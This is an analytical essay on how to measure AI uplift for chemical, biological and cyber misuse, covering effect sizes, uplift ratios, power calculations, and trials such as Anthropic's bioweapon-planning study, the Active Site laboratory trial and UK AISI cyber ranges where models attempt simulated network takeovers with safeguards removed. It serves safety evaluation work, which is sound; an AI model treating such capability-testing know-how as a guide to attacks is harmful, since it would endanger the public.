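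Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, combined a significance test with a minimum improvement. In this Amazon study, 527 people with little relevant training wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used a model. To count as "material uplift", an improvement had to pass a significance test with the Bonferroni correction and be at least 10% of the scale's range, which is 10 percentage points on a likelihood from 0 to 100%, or one point on an 11-point rating. It also had to appear both among people who planned with the model from the start and among people who used it to revise a plan they had already written. Only the radiological plans met all the conditions.

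The minimum size is useful because without it, a trivial gain could count as a finding in a very large trial. But the rule compares the minimum with the measured improvement, which varies by chance. If the true gain were exactly 10% of the range, about half of all trials would measure less than that. The rule also requires a significant result and agreement from a second comparison, which could make more trials fail. Failing the rule is therefore weak evidence that the true gain is below 10%. An interval for the gain would be more informative.

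### Anthropic's planning trial

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic tested whether the models helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the main steps.

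The control group scored 25% ± 13%, people with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, and people with Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%. The uplift differences are 38 and 17 percentage points. Anthropic reported uplift ratios of 2.53 and 1.70, both below the 2.8 that it associated with acceptable risk. The Sonnet 4 group used an earlier version of the model that was probably less capable, so its ratio may understate the uplift from the released model.

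Calculating d requires the standard deviation, but the account of the trial does not define its ± figures. They could be standard deviations, which describe the spread among participants. They could also be standard errors, which describe the uncertainty in a group's average and equal the standard deviation divided by √n, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval, which is about 1.96 standard errors. With nine people in each group, these three interpretations give very different values of d.

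| Meaning of ± | Standard deviation, control and Opus 4 | Opus 4: d | Opus 4: t | Sonnet 4: d | Sonnet 4: t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 13 points | 2.9 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Half of a 95% interval | 20 points | 1.9 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| Standard error | 39 points | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

For two groups of nine, the 5% cut-off for t is 2.12. If ± means a standard deviation, both models produced a significant improvement. If it means a standard error, neither did, though Opus 4 comes very close. (The middle row uses the multiplier for large samples. With the multiplier for nine people, the d for Opus 4 would be 2.2 and Sonnet 4 would just pass the cut-off.)

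The standard-error reading is probably wrong because it implies a standard deviation of 39 points around an average of 25%. Nearly everyone in the control group would have to score close to 0 or 100%, which is unlikely on a rubric with many separate steps. A table of published trials by Vaccaro and colleagues lists the result for Opus 4 as significant and the one for Sonnet 4 as not significant. Those labels fit the middle row best, but Vaccaro and colleagues may only have checked whether the published ranges overlap. The system card could have prevented this ambiguity by stating which statistic it reported.

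The ratio of 2.53 is imprecise under either reading of ±. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.6 if ± is a standard deviation, and from roughly 1.4 to 4.4 if it is half the width of a confidence interval. Both intervals include 2.8, so the trial can't establish that the true ratio is below that. Anthropic's conclusion was cautious enough to allow for this, since the company judged the result too close to its limit to clear the model.

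Anthropic also reported that all participants "hit critical failures". If that means that no plan would have worked, the completion rate was zero in every group, and so was the uplift in completed plans. In that case the d of 1.9, ordinarily an enormous effect, describes much better plans that would still have failed. Nine people are too few to conclude that success is rare, though, because even with a true completion rate of 28%, a group of nine would have no successes about one time in twenty.

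### From a shift in skill to completed tasks

A large gain in average score can produce many extra completions or almost none, depending on how hard the task is. To estimate how many, analysts can assume that skill follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), that people complete the task if their skill exceeds a fixed cut-off, and that access to the model raises everyone's skill by d standard deviations. If the completion rate without the model is p₀, the rate with it is p₁ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + d), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given point and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

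If 10% of people succeed without the model, the cut-off for success is 1.28 standard deviations above the average score. If the model raises everyone's score by 0.5 standard deviations, the cut-off is only 0.78 above the new average, and about 22% of people exceed it. At other baselines, the same shift would change the success rate by very different amounts.

| Success without the model | Success with the model (d = 0.5) | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio | People who need access for one extra success |
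|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4 points | 4.8 | about 260 |
| 10% | 22% | 12 points | 2.2 | about 9 |
| 50% | 69% | 19 points | 1.4 | about 5 |

The ratio is largest for the hardest task, where the model adds the fewest successes. Neither the ratio nor the difference is enough for a decision, because four extra successes per thousand people at a task that can kill thousands may matter more than 190 at a task that can't. A d of 0.5 is compatible with all three rows, so converting it into a level of danger requires an estimate of the baseline.

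Doctors often want to know the "number needed to treat", the number of patients who must receive a drug for one extra patient to recover, which corresponds to the last column of the table. Furukawa and Leucht (2011), in *How to Obtain NNT from Cohen's d*, tested this calculation on records of 4,278 patients from ten trials of drugs for schizophrenia. They defined recovery in nine ways, from a 10% to a 90% reduction in symptoms. The predicted number fell within the 95% interval of the observed number in 35 of 36 cases. Predictions from a rival method, which gives one number for each d whatever the baseline, fell within the interval in 20 of 36.

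For one drug with a d of 0.34 over placebo, the predicted number needed to treat rose from 7 patients, when recovery meant a 10% reduction in symptoms, to 19 when it meant a 70% reduction. The observed numbers were 6 and 25. Under the strictest definition, only 1% of patients on placebo recovered. The calculation predicted 74, but slightly fewer patients actually recovered on the drug than on placebo. Furukawa and Leucht found good agreement up to the 70% definition and called the results beyond it degenerate, because too few patients recovered. The method is well supported for common outcomes, but it is close to untested for outcomes that one person in a thousand achieves, and these rare successes matter most for catastrophic misuse.

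The estimate for rare successes is also sensitive to the spread of skill. Suppose a model raises the average by half a standard deviation but narrows the spread by 20%, because it helps weaker people more than stronger ones. The 0.1% in the top row would then fall to 0.06%, despite the higher average. With the same average gain and a spread 20% wider, it would rise to 1.5%. A trial with a few dozen people can't measure the spread well enough to tell these cases apart, and the average gain alone doesn't show which one applies.

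### The case for the ratio, and its limits

Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as a ratio and want it to be the primary metric for harmful capability. They argue that anyone can understand it, since 1.0 means no help and 5.0 means five times the performance. They also argue that it makes studies comparable whether the original measure was accuracy, items processed per minute or a subjective quality score. Their table of past trials lists ratios of 0.94 for a RAND study of attack planning, 1.15 for an OpenAI study of research tasks, and 2.5 for Opus 4.

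The ratio is easy to explain, but the claim that it makes results comparable is much weaker. When a score has a maximum, the baseline limits how large the ratio can be. The control group in Anthropic's trial scored 25%, so the ratio could not have exceeded 4, even if every Claude user had written a perfect plan. If the control group had scored 50%, the maximum would have been 2. As ordinary software improves and control groups do better, the maximum ratio falls, and a fixed threshold becomes harder for any model to reach. Odds ratios have no such ceiling, though they are harder to explain.

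A baseline of zero causes the opposite problem, because it makes the ratio infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would give such a result the highest level of scrutiny, but in a small trial a zero can easily be due to chance. Suppose 5% of people can complete a task and the model makes no difference. With nine people in each group, there is still a 23% chance that nobody in the control group succeeds and at least one person with the model does, which would trigger the highest level of scrutiny. An infinite ratio also hides the size of the effect, because it is the same whether 1 person in 100 succeeds with the model or 90 do.

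A more basic problem with ratios of rubric scores is that the zero may be arbitrary. Twenty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as ten, because zero degrees is not an absence of heat. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10 of the 100 points in Anthropic's rubric were for steps so simple that every participant earned them. If the graders dropped those points, the averages would be 15 and 53 instead of 25 and 63, and the ratio would rise from 2.5 to 3.5. The plans, the 38-point difference and the value of d would not change. Comparing ratios across "subjective quality scores" therefore partly compares how many easy points the rubrics include.

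A count of completed tasks does have a true zero, and the ratio works much better for it. If the number of attempts stays the same, doubling the completion rate doubles the number of completions. The ratio is therefore a reasonable choice when researchers count finishers, have enough of them in the control group to estimate the baseline, and publish both completion rates.

Vaccaro and colleagues also suggest a "synergy ratio", which divides the performance of people using AI by that of people alone or the AI alone, whichever is higher. This ratio can reveal a problem with an uplift trial, though it doesn't measure uplift itself. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with models scored 25.3% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, while the best model on its own scored 49.2%, giving a synergy ratio of 0.51. Novices who copied that model's answers would have done nearly twice as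 well, so the measured uplift understates what a more trusting or more practised user could get from the same tools.

### Original units or standard deviations

Statisticians have long argued over whether to report effects in their original units or in standard deviations. The psychologist Jacob Cohen, after whom d is named, popularised the labels "small", "medium" and "large" for values of d of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Baguley (2009), in *Standardized or simple effect size*, argues that effects in the original units are more robust and versatile for most purposes, and that researchers should report them with a confidence interval. The American Psychological Association, quoted in the University of Melbourne's *What is an effect size?*, similarly advises using the original units if they mean something in practice, such as cigarettes smoked per day.

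Baguley's main objection to d is that it can change with features of a study unrelated to the effect, such as the range of people recruited. A gain of 6 points gives a d of 0.3 if scores have a standard deviation of 20, but a d of 0.6 if the researchers recruit people of similar ability and the standard deviation is 10. The Amazon study set a minimum and a maximum level of training for its participants, which was sensible for its threat model but probably raised any d calculated from its results.

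Unreliable grading instead lowers d, because graders' random errors add to the spread of scores. If only 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between plans, a true d of 0.5 shrinks to about 0.42. Averaging several graders' scores for each plan, as Gupta and colleagues did, would give a larger d than using one grader, even if the model helped people equally in both studies.

Effect size also depends on the study's design. Some trials test the same people with and without a model, and analysts may divide the mean gain by the standard deviation of each person's change instead of the standard deviation between people. With a gain of 6 points, a standard deviation of 20 between people and a correlation of 0.8 between a person's two scores, this raises d from 0.30 to 0.47. Papers may report either number as "Cohen's d".

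Ferguson (2009), in *An Effect Size Primer*, points out that Cohen's labels for effect sizes don't match across measures. A "large" correlation of 0.5 converts to a d of about 1.15, well above the 0.8 that Cohen called large for d. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises against using the labels without a justification from the field in question. Safety evaluations have particular reason to avoid them, because on the cut-off calculation a "small" d of 0.2 raises a 10% success rate to 14%, which is 4 extra successes for every 100 people who try.

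One argument for standardising is that the original units are often as arbitrary as the spread. An article in *The Psychologist* notes that many studies use measures specific to their own materials, and that standardised effects let readers compare them. Readers who have not seen Deloitte's rubric cannot interpret a gain of six points on it, and nobody can average that gain with a gain of one point on Amazon's 11-point scale. Dividing each gain by its standard deviation puts both on one scale, so researchers can pool several small trials into one more precise estimate. With groups of 8 to 10 people, as in Anthropic's trial, pooling may be the only way to get a precise answer.

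This is a good argument for pooling trials that measure the same ability in similar people. It does not justify pooling trials of written plans with trials of laboratory work, because those measure different abilities. It also supports calculating d only as an addition to the original units. When the outcome is completed tasks, the original unit is already meaningful, so there is little reason to standardise it. For rubric scores, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting both forms with confidence intervals, along with each group's average, standard deviation and size. Readers can calculate d and t from those last three figures, but they cannot work out how many points people gained from d alone.

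## Measuring how many harmful tasks people complete with a model

To count completed tasks, researchers give a model to some people, withhold it from others and compare how many in each group finish. Researchers cannot assign the dangerous task itself, so they use a harmless substitute, and few people finish even that. The count therefore depends heavily on how they design the trial.

### How researchers design a trial

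The Active Site trial studied novices, so its researchers looked for adults around Boston with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory techniques. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 81% of participants were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they probably knew more biology than the average person. Real attackers don't volunteer for trials, so the practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed rely on students or professionals, whose motives and constraints differ from an attacker's.

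The proxy task should be hard for the same reasons as the dangerous one. Active Site chose five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of them formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The completion rate in the trial is not an estimate of how many novices would succeed at the real thing, because some conditions made the tasks easier than a real attempt and others made them harder. Nobody had to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and the researchers had simplified the cloning, but participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help.

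A small change to a proxy can remove the very difficulty that a model would have helped with. In one of the eight sets of tasks that Zhang and colleagues used, novices worked on a long virology design problem, and the researchers gave everyone the published paper behind it. Novices with models scored 53.4% and novices without them scored 58.2%, while models helped on all seven other sets. The researchers suspect that the paper turned a literature search into a reading exercise. (They had also left out a required part of the instructions by mistake, which may have affected the scores.)

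In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory describe a pilot trial with ten employees. They argue that very few people in the comparison group should be able to finish a good proxy task, because otherwise the model has no room to help. Their own task was too easy, and they suggest making such tasks harder with short deadlines, missing materials or mislabelled samples. These changes would also alter what the trial measures. For example, a model that is good at spotting mislabelled samples would produce uplift that an attacker with correctly labelled samples would not get.

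The comparison group at Active Site could search the web, watch videos and read forums, but the researchers blocked AI tools, email and messaging. Keeping a comparison group away from AI is difficult. One of Paskov's interviewees expects more cheating than in drug trials, where patients usually can't get the drug elsewhere. If a fifth of the comparison group secretly used a model and benefited as much as the group given one, a true uplift of 10 points would be measured as 8, and the trial would need about 56% more people to detect it. Paskov's interviewees recommend study laptops with blocked sites, separate schedules for the two groups, and an "amnesty" at the end so people can admit to cheating without penalty. In Active Site's exit survey, 4 of the 76 people in the comparison group reported occasional AI use, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

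Random assignment prevents the more able or more motivated people from ending up mostly in one group. An independent statistician assigned Active Site's participants using a public source of random numbers, so the staff could not influence who went into which group. For their written questions, Zhang and colleagues instead had ten people alternate between working with and without models in a fixed order. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample however many questions they answer.

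Models can change while a trial is running. One of Paskov's interviewees noticed that what was supposedly the same model had begun to refuse more requests. The comparison between groups is unreliable if an update reaches only some participants. It remains fair if everyone gets the update at the same time, but the result then describes a changing product instead of a fixed model. Active Site's participants could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including GPT-5 from 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 from 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The trial therefore measured the effect of access to the leading models of that summer and cannot show which of them helped. The developers had switched off their safety classifiers, so the result describes what people could do if safeguards failed.

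People also differ in how well they use AI. An interviewee at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete beginner might show little uplift but succeed after six months of practice. Active Site gave everyone four hours of training in using language models before assigning the groups, but each person's use still ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

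The definition of completion can matter as much as any of these choices. The Los Alamos volunteers had to insert a harmless gene into bacteria and get the bacteria to produce a protein, a task that took three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. All the results below come from these ten people.

| Definition of completion | Internet only | With o1 | Uplift difference | Uplift ratio |
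|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 40 points | 3.0 |
| Passed within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 20 points | 1.3 |
| Passed, and an instrument detected the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 20 points | 1.5 |

The last definition is the closest to real-world success, because two people passed every stage without making a detectable product. Staff also advised people who were stuck, so none of these rates measures what the volunteers could have done alone.

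Graders should not know which group a sample came from. At Active Site, two couriers who took no part in the grading collected the samples and mixed the groups together, and most of the measurements were made by instruments. Participants inevitably know whether they have a model, and their expectations may affect how hard they try. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

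Finally, researchers should fix the analysis before they learn who was in which group. Active Site registered its analysis plan in advance and counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. If they had been excluded, a model that led weaker participants to give up would have seemed to raise the completion rate. After the trial, the researchers cut the required virus yield to a fifth of the original figure because they had been able to supply only small amounts of one ingredient. A late change like this can be a way of choosing a result, but they made it before they knew who was in which group.

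### What the Active Site trial found

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 people without them (6.6%). The uplift was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The results for individual tasks look more favourable to the models.

| Task | Internet only | With models | Uplift ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
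| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |
| Core sequence (cell culture, cloning and virus production) | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, though cell culture comes close. The cell culture difference was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, and they tested only for improvement, which makes it easier to reach significance.

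The researchers pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the data with mild starting assumptions. They estimated that access to AI models makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. For the core sequence, the same method gave a ratio of 1.32, although the raw ratio was 0.79. The raw ratio depends on only nine finishers, and moving one from the comparison group to the model group would have raised it above 1. The pooled estimate uses far more data, but it relies on the assumption that the models' effects on the five tasks are similar. The researchers also designed this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

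Partial results were in the same direction. The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and the share of people who reached each step was higher in the model group for all but the final step of cloning. People with models also completed the cell culture task about six days sooner on average.

These findings fit together if models helped people make progress but did not get them past the hardest task. Cloning had a low success rate, and everyone had to pass it to complete the sequence, so faster cell culture could not increase the number who finished. The models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for cloning. People with models ordered their first materials sooner, but they were no quicker to order the correct ones.

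Before the results came in, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 12% of people would finish without models and 27% with them. The trial's interval for the uplift difference excludes the 15-point gain they predicted, so they were clearly wrong in that unit. Their predicted ratio of 2.25, however, lies within the interval for the core sequence. They may have erred mainly by overestimating what novices can do without help. Luca Righetti, one of the researchers, argues in a personal post on METR's website that the trial was valuable partly because it helped establish this baseline, on which experts had disagreed. Knowing the baseline will make an uplift difference of 15 points easier to interpret if a later trial finds one.

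### Larger gains at a computer

Before 2025, most public studies of this kind used written tasks. In 2024, OpenAI asked 50 biology experts and 50 students to answer questions about the steps of creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for experts and 0.25 points higher for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. With about 25 people in each group, a gain had to be at least about 0.8 standard deviations for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the study is weak evidence about current models.

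In a much more recent study by Zhang and colleagues, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to 17%. Novices with models also scored higher than experts on three of the four tests with expert results, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Zhang's participants used several of the same models as Active Site's, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so better models cannot explain the difference between the two studies. The kind of task probably explains much of it. Someone answering a written question can paste it into a model and copy the reply, but a novice whose cells are dying in a laboratory has to work out what to ask. Errors also matter more in a laboratory, where a wrong answer can waste days of work instead of losing a point on a test. Even when Zhang's novices with models said they were 100% confident, their average accuracy was only about 45%.

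The Active Site researchers suggest that test scores and laboratory results differ because experts write the test questions in technical language that novices would not use, and because novices have not learned to get the best out of models. Zhang's results favour the first explanation. The novices in that study gained a great deal when the questions supplied the technical language, so a lack of skill with AI can't be the whole explanation. But some of them had tested language models before, so their results may overstate what ordinary novices would gain.

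Which study better measures uplift depends on the threat model. Zhang's study measures how much models help people find and use difficult information, and Active Site's measures whether that help leads to a physical result. Zhang's might be more relevant if the attacker hires a trained technician, but Active Site's laboratory result is much more relevant for a novice working alone.

### Why rare completions are expensive to count

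The power of a trial is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. To compare completion rates of p₀ without the model and p₁ with it, each group needs about

n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

people, where p̄ is the average of the two rates. The value of z₁ depends on the permitted false-alarm rate and is 1.96 for the usual 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80% or 1.64 for 95%.

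| True completion rates | Uplift ratio | People per group for 80% power | People per group for 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 60% | 2 | 42 | 69 |
| 5% and 10% | 2 | 435 | 719 |
| 1% and 2% | 2 | 2,319 | 3,838 |
| 5% and 25% | 5 | 49 | 80 |

The first three rows all describe a doubling, but detecting a doubling from 1% takes about 55 times as many people as detecting one from 30%. This is mainly because a trial provides little information when almost everyone in both groups fails.

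Detecting the rise from 5% to 10% would take 870 people in total. At Active Site's average cost of about $12,400 per participant, the trial would cost $10.8 million. Many costs are fixed, so a larger trial should cost less per person, but 870 people on the same schedule would still spend about 136,000 hours in the laboratory. Most trials are far smaller. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants. With 55 people per group and a baseline of 5%, the model would have to raise completion to about 24% for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

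Active Site had planned for 75 people per group because it expected completion rates to be much higher, at 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. The researchers had assumed from pilot simulations that 58.5% of the comparison group would succeed at cloning, but only 18% did. At the observed completion rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

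Whether the trial was too small depends on what size of effect worries a decision-maker. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift ratio as an example of the smallest effect of concern and ask for 95% power to detect it. At a baseline of 5%, that takes about 80 people per group, and Active Site had 76 and 77. Its interval for the core sequence also excludes a fivefold rise. By this standard the trial was nearly large enough, and its result is reassuring. But it can't rule out a doubling, which could matter a great deal if each completion might kill thousands of people.

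The Los Alamos researchers propose a different way to choose the group size, which is to divide 1 by the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. For a determined attacker who gives up only 1% of the time, that means 100 people. They reason that such an attacker will keep trying, so successes that occur 1% of the time matter. But the rule gives too small a group even for this purpose, because 100 people provide only a 63% chance of seeing at least one such success. A 95% chance requires about 300 people.

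### What partial progress adds

Researchers can measure partial progress instead of running larger trials. A completion rate counts someone who failed at the last step the same as someone who never started. Recording how far each person got provides information from everyone and shows where a model helps. Active Site used this approach to find signs of a benefit that it could not detect from the nine people who finished.

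But people can get further through a task without more of them finishing it. Suppose that 20 of 100 people reach the last step without a model and 5 of them pass it. With a model, 40 people reach it. If a quarter of them pass, as before, the number of finishers doubles to 10. If the extra 20 people got that far only because the model helped them with the easier steps, they may all fail, leaving the number at 5. A measure of progress would show the same large gain in both cases.

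Researchers can also put a milestone in the wrong place. Active Site set one for each task in advance to mark partial success. For virus production, 10 people in the model group reached the milestone but 14 fully succeeded, so the milestone was harder to reach than full success. Another weakness of the 22 steps is that nobody can reach a late step without passing the earlier ones, so an early lead tends to carry over. Being ahead on 21 of them is therefore much weaker evidence than being ahead on 21 separate tests.

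The Los Alamos researchers recommend splitting a task into segments and letting people who fail one segment attempt the next. Each segment then gets a success rate based on everyone in the trial. Multiplying those rates can underestimate how many people would complete the whole task. In Active Site's comparison group, multiplying the success rates for cell culture, cloning and virus production gives 1.2%, but 6.6% of people completed all three. One reason is that only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production. Another is that people who are good at one task are likely to be good at others. Analysts who feed separate success rates into a risk model need to allow for these links between tasks.

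Partial progress is most useful as a supplement to the completion rate, which should remain the main result because only completed tasks can lead to the harm in question. Measuring partial progress can show that a model helped people despite a finding of "no significant effect" on completion, and where a better model might make a difference.

### How much error to accept

The dispute over false alarms also affects how large a trial must be. Vaccaro and colleagues, who worry more about missed effects, want 95% power with a false-alarm rate of 5%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* would allow only 0.5% for new claims about what AI causes. The Los Alamos researchers would describe what people do instead of running formal tests.

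The first two standards can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. If the true completion rates are 5% and 10%, a trial with 435 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% false-alarm rate. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.5% reduces that chance to about 50%. Getting back to 80% would require about 740 people per group, and satisfying both standards at once would require about 1,100.

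The argument of Vaccaro and colleagues is stronger for a decision about release, and it arguably supports a more lenient standard than theirs. With 95% power, the chance of missing the effect is 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate, although they say that a miss is worse. If it is, developers should accept more false alarms than misses, for example by acting on results with a false-alarm rate of 10% or 20%. A larger number of harmless models would then face restrictions.

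The stricter standard is more suitable for published claims that others will build on. According to the guidelines, replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the original ones. The guidelines also recommend grading evidence as "suggestive", "strong" or "very strong" instead of calling it significant or not. A developer would then still see a worrying but uncertain result, so the two positions are closer than they look from their numbers. Neither standard has much of a track record, and the guidelines acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following them improves research.

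The Los Alamos researchers argue that formal tests don't make sense because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation, and outcomes are too hard to measure. This is unconvincing in general, since random assignment and confidence intervals can handle variation between people, but it is fair for their own pilot. With five people per group, chance alone would produce a gap of three finishers with the model to one without, or a larger gap, about a quarter of the time. A significant result would have required at least four more finishers in the group with the model than in the group without it.

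Their observations were more informative than the count. An earlier version of the study used a ChatGPT that could see and speak, which repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. This suggests that unfamiliar equipment is a weak point for novices who rely on a model, which a completion rate would not have shown. Large trials can collect such observations too, so researchers have to choose between describing and testing only if they can't afford more than a handful of participants.

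### Whether novices are the right people to study

Some critics object that novices are the wrong people to test. A trained biologist, or a team of them, is much closer to being able to cause a catastrophe, so even a little help could matter more. Experts can also recognise bad advice and ask better questions. The Active Site researchers suggest that this may be why trained scientists have worked successfully with AI on research while the novices in their study struggled. Experts also gained more than students in OpenAI's 2024 study, though both gains could have been due to chance.

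One reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If models let even a small share of them do work that once required years of training, many more people could become capable of an attack. Experts could already do some of this work, so a model has less room to raise their completion rate on standard tasks. Novice trials are also more practical. Righetti notes that expert teams are harder to recruit, that success is harder to define when the goal is a new design, and that research on dangerous subjects needs more oversight. A months-long expert trial would also need hundreds of specialists, which would be close to impossible to find.

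These replies justify studying novices but not applying the results to experts. Active Site found no clear sign that people with more biology experience gained more or less from models on the cell culture task. Since everyone in the trial was a novice, that comparison provides little evidence about professionals. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now.

A related objection is that the participants were novices at using AI as well as at biology. Righetti warns that trials may underestimate real-world capability because people may learn to use models better and others may build tools that make the models more useful. One of Paskov's interviewees distinguishes how well people do with a model today from how well they would do in a few years if a developer released it, two questions that researchers often confuse. Active Site's trial measured the first. Its results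 probably underestimate the second, though heavier use of models within the trial did not predict success at cell culture, so practice alone may not help much.

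## Choosing units for cyber attacks and persuasion

Researchers who study biological risk have to replace the dangerous task with a harmless one and then argue about how similar the two are. Those who study cyber attacks can let a model attack a simulated network from start to finish, and those who study persuasion can let a model try to change the minds of consenting adults and then see what those people do. These measurements come closer to real harm than a score on written questions, but each leaves out something a decision-maker needs.

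### Steps and completions of a simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute built a cyber range called "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that testers can attack safely. A full takeover takes 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take humans 20 hours. The Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

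The average doesn't show that most of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 came from its three completed attempts. Those account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18, not far above Opus 4.6. Steps also differ in difficulty, so completing 22 of 32 doesn't mean a model has done 69% of the work. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones and measures progress by those instead.

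As in laboratory trials, full completions are more relevant than partial progress but much less precise. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% interval for the true completion rate runs from about 11% to 60%. A later checkpoint (a newer saved version of the same model) succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval of 31% to 83%. Two equally able models would differ by three or more completions about a quarter of the time in 10 attempts each. The improvement is probably real, though, because the later checkpoint was also the first model to complete the Institute's second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

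Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the objection that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 and the first Mythos checkpoint each completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts each are too few to show that the two models perform equally well.

A small improvement in a model's success rate at each step can sharply raise its completion rate on a long chain. If all 32 steps were equally hard, a model that passed each one 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of its attempts. Raising the pass rate per step to 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%. The completion rate also depends on how much computing the testers allow. The Institute allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and found that Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

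The Last Ones has no defenders, and setting off security alerts carries no penalty. The testers also gave the model access to the network and told it to attack, so the count does not cover attacks a model starts unasked. A model with a 30% completion rate would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. This assumes that a failure does not hinder later attempts, but staff on a well-defended network might shut the attacker out after the first one. The Institute therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once someone has given it access.

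A failure on a range can be just as hard to interpret. The first Mythos checkpoint never completed Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. But the model got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so we can infer little from its failure about its ability to attack industrial systems.

### Human working time

Two ranges are too few to track progress over several years, so the Institute tracks it with a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability. Task length is measured by how long human experts take. METR first developed the method for software tasks.

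To calculate a model's time horizon, analysts run it on many tasks with known human completion times and fit a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. One such curve is P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where P is the probability of success, t is the human time, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls. If h is 60 minutes and k is 1, the model succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 80% of 15-minute tasks and 95% of three-minute tasks. Its horizon is therefore 60, 15 or 3 minutes, depending on the success rate required.

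The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes under these conditions. In November 2025 the Institute estimated that the horizon of the leading models was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9 a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends.

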